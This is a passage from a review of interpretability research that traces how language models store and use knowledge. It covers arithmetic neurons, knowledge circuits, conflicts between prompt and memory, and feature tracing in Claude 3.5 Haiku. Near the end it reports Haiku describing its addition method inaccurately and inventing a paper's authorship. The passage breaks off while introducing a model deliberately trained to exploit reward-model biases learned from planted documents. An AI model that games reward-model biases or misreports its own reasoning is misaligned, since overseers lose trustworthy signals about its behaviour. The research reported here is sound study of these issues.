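The shares are also fractions of different totals. The 4.2% share for facts means that the late layers contribute little compared with the early layers at the subject, though they may still have some effect. Part of the contrast comes from the questions themselves, because a fact usually depends on one name, so recall can begin there, whereas a calculation has no answer until the model has processed both numbers. The experiment is still good evidence that arithmetic and facts depend most on different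 layers, at different positions in the prompt.

Training can strengthen the late site. Pythia 2.8B correctly answered only 0.9% of questions with three numbers, such as "What is the sum of 4 and the product of 2 and 3?" Stolfo and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 examples of each of 29 question types. This raised its accuracy to 39.7% and the late layers' share of the effect from 13.5% to 24.7%. But the share also roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.6%, when the compared questions had the same final result, so much of the late layers' effect did not depend on that result. One possible reason is that these questions have an intermediate result, such as 2 × 3, that can differ even when the final results are the same.

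### Neurons within one layer

Two tasks can use the same layer without using the same neurons. Stolfo and colleagues examined MLP layer 19 of GPT-J, which had the largest effect of the late layers on every task. The layer's output at each token consists of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers treated each of these as a neuron. They patched the neurons one at a time, ranked them by their average effect on each task, and compared the top 400:

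| Tasks compared | Overlap | Neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in numerals and in words | 50% | About 200 |
| Arithmetic and number retrieval | 22–23% | 88–92 |
| Arithmetic and facts | 9–10% | 36–40 |
| Two random rankings | 9.8% | 39 |

To get the last row, suppose that the two rankings are unrelated. Each neuron in the first top 400 then has a 400 in 4,096 chance of being in the second, so the expected number in common is:

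400 × 400 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 39, or 9.8% of 400

The standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points, so the overlap between arithmetic and facts is what chance would produce, while the overlap between arithmetic and number retrieval is far above chance.

An overlap at the level of chance means that a neuron's importance for arithmetic does not predict its importance for facts. If the two tasks used separate neurons, the overlap would be close to zero. Chance overlap could also arise if the ranking for facts were mostly noise, which is plausible in a layer that contributes little to recall. Stolfo and colleagues note that the comparison ignores the size of the effects, so it treats the strongest neuron and the 400th alike.

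### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied what the late MLP layers do with the numbers in two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and examined the units inside the MLP layers, whereas Stolfo and colleagues had patched the layers' outputs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, about 200 of these units (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic.

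Many of these units respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number lies within a certain range. The model answers 158 to 226 − 68 because many units each add a little to that number's logit, so no single unit has to pick out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that together give the right answer without following a general procedure for subtraction.

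An automatic test matched 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule. The researchers had defined the types after looking at the units' activity, so this figure alone does not show that the model relies on the rules. To test whether it does, they set all the units for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on calculations to which the rule applied, and fell less on others. Disabling units from several rules that applied to the same calculation made the model fail much more often than disabling the same number of units from unrelated rules.

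This is strong evidence that the rules contribute to the answers, but they may be more organized than the word "bag" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that separate groups of MLP units handle different digits. For 347 + 231, three separate groups produce the results of 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2. The paper found such groups in a range of models, including models that split numbers into tokens differently, and argues that models use a structured process and not merely heuristics.

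The two accounts are partly compatible, since a unit that responds to the last digits of two numbers is also following a narrow rule. They differ on whether such rules together form a method. The example 347 + 231 needs no carrying, but 347 + 285 does. A model that handled each digit in complete isolation would get the second sum wrong, so some further mechanism must handle carrying. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which also swaps numbers and operators, concludes that researchers still lack a unified explanation of how models do arithmetic. These experiments test answers that a model gives at once, without writing out its working.

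The evidence is mixed on whether this collection of units is a module. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which removing arithmetic neurons severely damaged arithmetic but left many other abilities comparatively intact, as one would expect from a module. But Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important units for each operation were unique to it, and they analysed four circuits instead of one. "Arithmetic" may be too broad a category to correspond to a single set of units.

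### Circuits for several kinds of knowledge

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, using the same method for four kinds of knowledge. They extracted circuits from GPT-2 medium for 14 relations, which they grouped as linguistic (such as a word's antonym), commonsense (the colour inside a fruit), factual (a country's language) and biased (the gender associated with an occupation). To find each circuit, they removed the connections between parts of the model one at a time and kept those whose removal lowered the probability of the right answer by more than a set amount.

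They then ran each circuit alone on new examples of the same relation and counted how often the right answer was among the top ten predictions. The average was 0.47 for the circuits, 0.44 for the full model and 0.00 for random circuits of the same size. A small part of the model can do about as well as the whole on average, but the results varied widely between relations. The circuit for the languages of countries scored 0.75 against the full model's 0.16, while the circuit for the colours of fruit scored 0.13 against the full model's 0.93.

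Yao and colleagues suggest that some circuits do better because they exclude noise from the rest of the model. A circuit might instead do better by favouring common answers of the right type. For example, a circuit that always ranked ten major languages at the top would often be right about a country's language without using anything the model had learned about that country. The method also replaces removed connections with zeros, which can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the task. Most importantly, a circuit that is sufficient for one relation may also be used for others.

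To test exclusiveness, researchers have to compare circuits. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The other half used language for something else, such as naming capitals, comparing years or keeping track of which object is in which box. Each circuit was just large enough to reproduce 85% of the model's performance.

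The median overlap between two circuits' connections was 0.11. Circuits for two linguistic-form tasks overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15, so there was no single language region. The circuits for recalling a country's capital and a capital's country overlapped much more, at 0.43. In Llama 3, the circuit for simple arithmetic did not overlap especially strongly with the one for comparing years, even though both tasks involve numbers.

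Every circuit included every MLP layer, so at this level of detail, different kinds of knowledge occupy the same layers. They differ in how much each layer contributes and in which connections they use. When Hanna and colleagues excluded the connections common to all circuits, the circuits shrank by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

They also tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task. They kept the circuit's connections intact on the new task and gave all other connections the values from an altered prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's full performance, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the altered prompt. The median score was 0.11 between two tasks of linguistic form and 0.14 between two of the other tasks, compared with 0.01 to 0.05 between the groups. The tasks of linguistic form therefore have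 something in common that counting shared connections doesn't reveal, although even their circuits perform poorly on each other's tasks.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same test on arithmetic, with better controls for wording. They asked five models to calculate "2 * 1 + 3", to calculate "two times one plus three", or only to spell out the expression in words. If circuits depend on vocabulary, calculating and spelling out the same numerals should share one. If they depend on the operation, the two forms of calculation should. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B, with circuits that contain the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effects:

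| Circuit taken from | Calculating with numerals | Calculating with words | Spelling out | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculating with words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, which fits the 50% overlap between neurons in GPT-J. Neither can handle verb agreement. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, but the separation is much clearer in one direction. The verb-agreement circuit scores 0.24 on calculation, which is 40% of the calculation circuit's own score. In Gemma 2, the corresponding score was only 0.02, so the amount of sharing depends on the model.

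The researchers suggest that a few heavily used connections may move information for several tasks, and warn that circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent. The circuit for spelling out also scored 0.48 on calculation. Kisako and colleagues found less of this transfer when they adjusted the size of each circuit to its task, so the fixed-size circuit probably contained connections that spelling does not need.

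Kisako and colleagues also asked models to name the part of an expression to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". A person would normally work this out before calculating. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on calculation. The researchers suspect that the models do not go through the expression step by step, which would be consistent with their using a collection of heuristics.

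### Time, places and medicine

Some studies look for parts that specialize in a narrower subject. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) compared circuits for facts that change over time with circuits for facts that do not. In Llama 2, two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost all the circuits for time-dependent facts and in none of the circuits for timeless facts. Disabling them worsened predictions about particular years. Most MLP layers appeared in both kinds of circuit, and no head was exclusive to timeless facts.

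This difference between the two kinds of knowledge is real, but the model may not store them in different places. In the paper's interpretation, the heads link a year to a subject. A head could do this for presidents, football clubs or anything else that changes, without storing any of the facts.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested geography with puzzles that leave out a step. In "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," the next word should be "Ottawa", because Oshawa is in Canada, but the prompt never mentions a country. The researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 one puzzle where the answer was the capital of a city's country and another where it was the telephone code of a university's country. They then copied the output of one pair of attention heads from the second puzzle into the first.

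The capital of the second puzzle's country rose into the top ten predictions at least 73% of the time, usually from a rank in the hundreds or thousands. If the heads carried the answer, the model should have produced a telephone code instead. The heads therefore carry the country itself, in a form that the model can use for different questions. A large effect on a single type of prompt would not have identified this information. The heads may also handle information unrelated to geography.

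The evidence from medicine is weaker. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) reports an experiment in which OLMo 7B described patients with a given disease, such as multiple sclerosis. The researchers copied a pattern associated with men into the output of MLP layer 18 at the last part of the disease's name. The pattern didn't change the patient's gender at its normal strength, but it made every patient male at twice that strength or more. As with the amplified neurons in the study of clinical notes, this shows that the layer can control the patient's gender, but doesn't establish that it normally does.

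*Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) also uses activation patching, to study classes of drugs, and *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) uses it to study the relative positions of places. An experiment on drugs alone can find the parts of a model that matter for drugs, but showing that those parts are specific to medicine would also require a comparison task, like the number retrieval task used for arithmetic.

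### Values in the training text

Rocchetti and Ferrara raise the possibility of mapping the values in a model's training documents, but they report no experiment. None of the studies of arithmetic, language, time, geography or medicine tests the idea. The nearest evidence is the correlation that Yahia and colleagues found between stereotypes and word counts in the training text.

A direct test would start with two collections of text that express values that differ in a known way, for example about whether it is wrong to disobey parents. Researchers would train one model on each collection, write pairs of prompts about such cases, and check whether the models' answers differ in the same way as the texts. They would also need prompts on unrelated subjects to check that the difference is not a general change in style.

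Most of this test would not require patching. The total effect of changing a prompt already shows whether a model treats disobedience as worse than obedience, and by how much. Patching could then show which heads or layers produce the difference, but not what the value is, just as knowing that layer 19 of GPT-J is important for arithmetic does not reveal the answer to 25 + 7.

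## Setting stored knowledge against the prompt

A right answer is evidence that a model has learned a fact only if the answer could not have come from the prompt. If a prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then asks which city it is in, "Paris" may come from the weights, the text, or both. Researchers separate the two sources by making the prompt contradict something the model knows. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) prompted models with "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" does not appear in this prompt, so a model that gives that answer must have drawn on its weights, while one that answers "London" has almost certainly copied from the prompt.

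### Three swaps on one conflict prompt

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, added an instruction to a prompt of this kind. The prompt contains a statement that London is the capital of France, an instruction to ignore the context, and then a question asking for the capital. The correct answer is "Paris", or "London" if the instruction is to use only the context. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to follow both instructions. They then copied the outputs of chosen attention layers at the last token from one run (the source) into another (the target).

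| What differs between the prompts | Source answer | Target answer | If the target switches to the source answer, the copied outputs carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction (ignore or listen) | Paris | London | The choice between memory and text, or the chosen answer |
| The country in the question (France or Italy), with "ignore" in both | Paris | Rome | The recalled city, or what later layers need to recall it |
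| The city in the text (London or Rome), with "listen" in both | London | Rome | The copied city, or what later layers need to copy it |

The swap between countries is the most useful for studying stored knowledge. "Paris" appears in neither prompt, so if the patch makes the model output it, the model must have retrieved it from its weights.

When only the instruction differed, patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to turn "London" into "Paris" and the reverse. Patching alone doesn't show whether these layers carry the choice between recalling and copying or the city itself. When the researchers decoded the intermediate hidden states, "London" stayed improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that layers 12 to 16 carry the choice and later layers supply the city. Recalled and copied cities entered at different layers, although both swaps needed layer 24.

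Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction in the hidden state after layer 16 that encodes the choice between the text and memory. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along this direction to 6 for the text and −6 for memory. The model gave the right answer under both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked for 73% in the chat model they had not fine-tuned, so fine-tuning probably did not create it. This direction controls which source the model uses, and the facts themselves must be somewhere else.

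### Heads that suppress copying

Yu and colleagues looked for single attention heads that favour either the prompt or stored knowledge. When the prompt contradicted a capital that Pythia 1.4B had learned, the model gave the prompt's city 26% of the time and the learned capital 43% of the time. Reversing and slightly weakening the contribution of one head in layer 15 raised the share for the prompt's city to 86.2% and cut the share for the learned capital to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the learned capital's share only to 50%.

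Yu and colleagues call this a "memory head", which suggests that it helps to retrieve the capital. A head that only suppressed copying could have much the same effect. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found two heads in GPT-2 small that favour the learned fact, but both attend mainly to the false answer in the prompt and lower its logit. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested such heads on prompts containing true statements. Strengthening the heads could suppress the true answers too, so they seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is false.

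The Pythia head may do more than this, because its weights promote geographical words. It also did not control the model's choice on facts from other subjects. Whether or not it does more, its large effect does not show that it stores the capitals.

### Fakepedia

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, replaced the one-line contradiction with a paragraph. They took facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and swapped each object for another of the same type to which the model assigned a very low probability. They then had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia-style paragraph around each false fact, such as one describing iOS 8 as a revolutionary operating system from Nintendo. The dataset, Fakepedia, has 6,090 paragraphs that support the false fact directly and 5,340 that require a further step of reasoning.

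Models varied widely in how often they followed the paragraphs. When they had to choose between the true and the false answer and were not told to rely on the text, Mistral 7B followed the direct paragraphs 90% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 1%. Llama 2 7B also followed them 1% of the time, but this rose to 58.9% when it had to continue a sentence instead of choosing an option.

The researchers changed causal tracing in two ways to study GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They replaced the subject's tokens with an end-of-text marker, because their results had depended heavily on the amount of noise. They also restored all the layers at one token together. This made the procedure 48 times faster for GPT-2 XL, but it could no longer distinguish between layers. They reported each effect as the share of the original answer's lost probability that was recovered.

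When the models departed from the paragraph, MLP outputs had a large effect at the last subject token, the same site that causal tracing had found for stored facts. When the models followed the paragraph, no component stood out, and Monea and colleagues conclude that following a text is a more distributed process than recall. Their design may have contributed to this result. They corrupted the subject but left the false answer in the paragraph intact, so they were unlikely to detect a route that starts at the answer's position.

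They also trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart from the internal effects alone. For each answer, it used 18 numbers measuring the effects of hidden states, MLP layers and attention in each of six groups of tokens. On held-out examples from a balanced set of 4,000 GPT-2 XL answers, it was right 92.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used only the output probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs reached 76.3%. The MLP effect at the last subject token was the most informative feature.

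The internal effects therefore reveal a good deal about where an answer came from. But the classifier learned to detect answers that depart from the text, which include wrong guesses as well as recalled facts. Its training and test examples also came from the same dataset, so its accuracy on ordinary documents could be lower.

### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied ATLAS, a model trained jointly with its search component. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a supporting text, so it could always have answered from memory. The table shows how its answer to "What is the capital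 of Sweden?" changed with the text.

| What the text states | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Milan became Sweden's capital in 1634 | Milan | 0.95 |
| Milan became the capital in 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| Milan has been famous in Sweden since 1634 | Milan | 0.98 |
| Milan has been famous since 1634 (no country named) | Stockholm | 0.67 |
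| Milan became Italy's capital in 1634 | Stockholm | 0.64 |

ATLAS copies from the text when the text seems relevant and otherwise relies on what it learned in training. Its test of relevance is crude, since it answers "Milan" with near certainty after a sentence that mentions Sweden but no capital.

Farahani and Johansson ran two mediation experiments to find what causes this behaviour. They first compared texts that differed only in the object, such as Stockholm and Milan, and measured which states moved the odds towards the false answer. Almost all of the effect came from the object's tokens, with the middle MLP layers contributing most. The subject and relation were identical in both texts, so this comparison was unlikely to show what they do.

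The researchers therefore kept the false object and added noise to the text's subject or relation instead. Both had similar effects on whether ATLAS followed the text. In the early layers, the states at the subject and relation mattered, and in later layers the object became more important. Farahani and Johansson infer that the model first checks whether the text is relevant and then extracts the answer. Results were similar with documents from ATLAS's own search component. However, ATLAS was trained on both good and bad documents, and a model without such training may not have learned the same check.

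*From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, take a "shortcut" through a text in the prompt that contains the right answer and hardly use their memory. Adding such a text reduced the MLP effect at the last subject token in Llama 2 from 0.2 to 0.0375 on a sample of 50 prompts. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a later account of the work, reaches the same conclusion and reports a drop of about 10 times for Llama 2 and 35 times for Phi-2. With the text present, stopping the last token from attending to the question's subject lowered the probability of the answer by less than 5%.

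The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because the text and the weights supplied the same answer. If either source is enough, blocking one changes little, even if the model normally uses both. Wadhwa and colleagues also corrupted both the subject and the whole text in one condition but only the subject in the other, so they measured the two effects against different corrupted inputs. A false answer in the text, as in the ATLAS experiments, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

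### Rumours about purple grass

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how confidently a prompt makes a false claim. "The grass is definitely purple" has high authority, and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple" has low authority. They then had the model name the colour of the grass and compared its scores for 12 colours.

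They first used prompts in which the claim was true, so that text and memory agreed. At every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted the average hidden state under low authority from the average under high authority. The result is one direction per layer. They then turned to the false claims and exchanged only the values along these directions between matched prompts:

new state = old state + (other prompt's value − own value) × direction

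Giving a rumour the value from "definitely" made it persuade the model more often, and the opposite swap made "definitely" less persuasive, as expected if these values contribute to the choice. Shih and colleagues add the two changes and divide by the original difference between high and low authority, which gives 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for OLMo 2 7B. Random directions scored close to zero. Complete success in both swaps would score 200%, so the average swap in Qwen closed about a third of the original difference.

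The researchers next asked whether more directions would help, and whether the effect would extend to new facts. They fitted up to four directions per layer on 36 objects and tested them on 24 others. This time they averaged the two swaps, so a full effect would be 1:

| Directions per layer | Effect on unseen colour facts | Shuffled-label versions that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.326 | Not reported |
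| 2 | 0.691 | 99 of 99 |
| 3 | 0.755 | Not reported |
| 4 | 0.836 | 66 of 99 |

The second direction more than doubled the effect on facts the researchers had not used for fitting. The last column gives the results of a control in which they shuffled the labels for high and low authority before fitting the directions. These results were usually as good or better, probably because the two prompts in a pair differ only in authority. Copying a larger part of the hidden state between them brings over more of whatever affects the answer, even if the labels used to choose that part were meaningless. The extra directions do influence the choice, but this experiment gives no grounds for calling them authority directions.

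The evidence for the original directions is stronger within the colour task, where they clearly beat matched control directions. They transferred poorly to questions about what objects are made of, closing 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for directions fitted to materials. In another test, a direction fitted to facts about countries separated high from low authority almost perfectly in prompts about states, and a direction fitted to states did the same for countries. But swapping values along the country direction at any single layer barely changed the model's answers, so, as with probes, there was little evidence that the easily detected information influenced them.

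### A fact found only in the prompt

Some facts cannot have been in the training text. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) mainly tests whether a model can use vectors added to its hidden states to remember what a user said. A supporting experiment traces an ordinary fact in the prompt: "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?"

Jumle ran the same prompt with "Rocky", copied in hidden states from the "Pepper" run, and measured how much of the shift in the logit difference between the two names this reproduced. Copying the state at "dog" in the question reproduced none of the shift (0.00) at any layer. Copying the state at the name reproduced all of it (1.00) up to the late layers.

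The score at the changed word must be 1.00 in the first layers, but the fact that it stays at 1.00 for most of the network is informative. So is the zero at "dog", which comes after the name and could have picked it up through attention. The model apparently keeps the name at the position where the user stated it and retrieves it only in late layers. Blocking attention from the answer's position to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and it had this effect only in the last layers. The rest of the benefit must come through other tokens.

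For stored facts, by contrast, the subject's last token is the main site. This difference could help identify where an answer came from, and it fits the ATLAS result that copying depends on the object's tokens. The evidence is still thin, because Jumle used seven facts and two models with at most 2 billion parameters, and the main evidence for the stored-fact site comes from noise instead of a word swap. Tracing a learned fact and a stated fact with the same swap in the same model would be a better comparison.

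### Conflict as evidence of learning

If a model's answer contradicts the prompt but is factually correct, it is better evidence of learning than a correct answer alone, because the model can't have copied it from the prompt. The model could still have guessed or used a heuristic, so the filters for surface cues remain necessary.

Yu and colleagues also counted how often each country appears in the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. The more often a country appeared, the more often the model gave its real capital despite the prompt. Like the link between stereotypes and word counts, this is only a correlation.

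*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the test on 31 models, using general word frequencies instead of counts from the Pile. The pattern appeared in 17 of them, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. The paper suggests that models trained on far more text may store even rarely mentioned countries well, or that the general frequencies may not match the text those models were trained on. Changing only the wording of the question altered the share of learned answers by up to 95 percentage points, so that share is a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has stored.

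A model that follows the prompt may have stored the correct fact without using it, or may never have learned it. Fouilhé and colleagues separated these cases by asking for the same facts without the contradiction. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so they had no stored answer that conflicted with the false author in the prompt. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85% of the time, so the prompt did conflict with what they had learned. Any conflict experiment needs this baseline, and Fakepedia and the ATLAS study applied it when choosing their facts.

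Even when researchers measure a baseline, they assume that the model has one stored answer. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines models that learned contradictory information in training and give different answers to similar questions. To detect this, researchers have to ask for the fact in several wordings before they introduce a false statement. Otherwise they may conclude that the prompt overrode the stored answer when the model had already stored conflicting ones.

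## Tracing knowledge through learned features in larger models

Patching a head or an MLP layer can show that the component affects a model's answer, but it doesn't show what the component's output represents. An MLP output that changes a prediction from "Rome" to "Paris" might represent Paris, France or the French language. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need mediators that each correspond to a single concept, and a model's components rarely do.

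### Neurons, layers and features

Mueller and colleagues compare the available mediators:

| Mediator | Advantage | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full layer | There are few of them, so even slow methods are affordable | Each holds many kinds of information, and changing it has side effects |
| Attention head | Researchers can test every head | Most heads do several jobs, and others may compensate for a disabled one |
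| Single neuron | Researchers can test every neuron | Many neurons respond to unrelated things |
| Group of neurons | A group can capture a concept spread over several neurons | There are too many groups to test, and each may mix in more concepts |
| Subspace | It can match a concept that no set of neurons isolates | Finding it usually takes labelled examples or a specific hypothesis |
| Learned feature | It often corresponds to one nameable concept | Finding it requires extra training, which can distort the result |

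Testing every group of neurons is infeasible even in a small model. The 768 neurons in one GPT-2 small hidden state can form 2⁷⁶⁸, or about 10²³¹, groups.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition. A network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are active at once and each concept has its own direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Learned features are an attempt to recover these directions. They may miss some concepts. For example, language models appear to represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can capture.

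### How a transcoder produces features

Researchers find features by training a second network on the language model's internal values. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a vector of these values from a small number of active features. A transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, learns to imitate an MLP layer instead. It learns to produce the layer's output from the same input, so it can replace the layer.

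Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version developed at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Each feature has a learned vector for reading and a set of learned vectors for writing. The product of the reading vector and the hidden state gives the feature's activation, which counts as zero below a threshold. The feature then adds its writing vectors, scaled by the activation, to the imitated MLP output of its own layer and every later one. Training minimizes the sum of two quantities:

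loss = squared difference between real and imitated MLP outputs + penalty for active features

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes using many features for a token. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name each feature after training, based on the passages that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

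The imitation is far from perfect. For Haiku, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features. On prompts that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's about half the time.

### From features to a graph

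To trace one answer, researchers build an attribution graph, a map of how the active features influence one another:

1. They run the prompt, record the active features and hold the attention weights at their values for this prompt. Wherever the imitated MLP output differs from the real one, they add an error term to make up the difference.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. With attention and normalization fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up.
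3. They remove the weakest contributors. The default settings cut the number of nodes to about a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
4. They group features with related meanings by hand, such as several that respond to Texas.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines each connection in such a graph as a direct effect, which excludes any influence that passes through other features. But the first four steps describe the transcoder's approximation of the model, so they only provide hypotheses. The fifth step tests these causally, although the experimenters hold the MLP outputs fixed over the range of layers they change, so the effects on features within that range have to match the graph.

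Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore give most weight to changes in the final output. They applied the method to Haiku and gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, so they show that certain mechanisms exist in the model but not how common they are.

### From Dallas to Austin

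Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have recalled that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorized a similar sentence. The prompt never mentions Texas, but the graph contained a group of Texas features that received input from "Dallas" and promoted "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups of features by suppressing them. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model produce words that were not capitals.

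They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Neither California nor Sacramento appears in that prompt, so the link between them must come from the weights. This result is much more specific than those of the one-step recall experiments, which show where a subject's information enters but not which intermediate fact the model used.

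The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model therefore seems to combine two-step recall with a shortcut, perhaps learned because the two cities often appear together in text.

The swap does not measure an indirect effect in Pearl's sense, because Lindsey and colleagues chose how strongly to suppress and activate the features instead of copying their values from the other prompt. Swapping in a place other than a US state required a stronger intervention. In another experiment, they used features from an English prompt to turn requests for the opposite of "small" into requests for a synonym. This worked in English, French and Chinese but required about four times the features' natural activation, so it shows little about how much the features normally contribute.

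### Sums inside citations

Features can also show whether a model reuses one piece of knowledge in different settings. When Haiku computes 36 + 59, it uses a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

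Haiku had apparently learned a small addition table that it can apply even in text that doesn't contain a written sum. When asked how it added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. But the graph showed separate routes for the last digit and the approximate total, similar to the narrow rules Nikankin and colleagues had found in open models. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached the answer.

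### Names the model recognizes

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for features that track whether the model can answer a question. They gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it generated an apology for being unable to answer. The graph showed that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further.

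For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this default. Activating the same features in the Batkin prompt caused the model to make up a sport for Batkin, such as chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes led the model to express uncertainty, with words such as "Underspecified".

Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, and noticeable effects generally required activations well above normal levels. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

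Feature tracing suggests how some false answers arise. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These features seem to respond to a familiar name even when the model lacks the particular fact, so their activity is poor evidence that the model has learned that fact.

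### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

In the medical case, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly abnormal liver tests. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active, even though the word does not appear in the prompt. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. Decreased appetite is a common symptom of gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, and features for those disorders were also active.

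This is better evidence of medical knowledge than the earlier experiment that changed patients' gender, because when the intervention removed one diagnosis, the answer shifted to a symptom of a plausible alternative. But it is only one textbook case. In another case, about a man with signs of heart failure, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the competing diagnoses.

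### Knowledge from planted documents

In one experiment, the researchers knew the source of the model's knowledge in advance. The training text of this specially prepared model included fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Developers had trained the model to satisfy some of the biases but not this one, so the model could only have learned about it from the documents.

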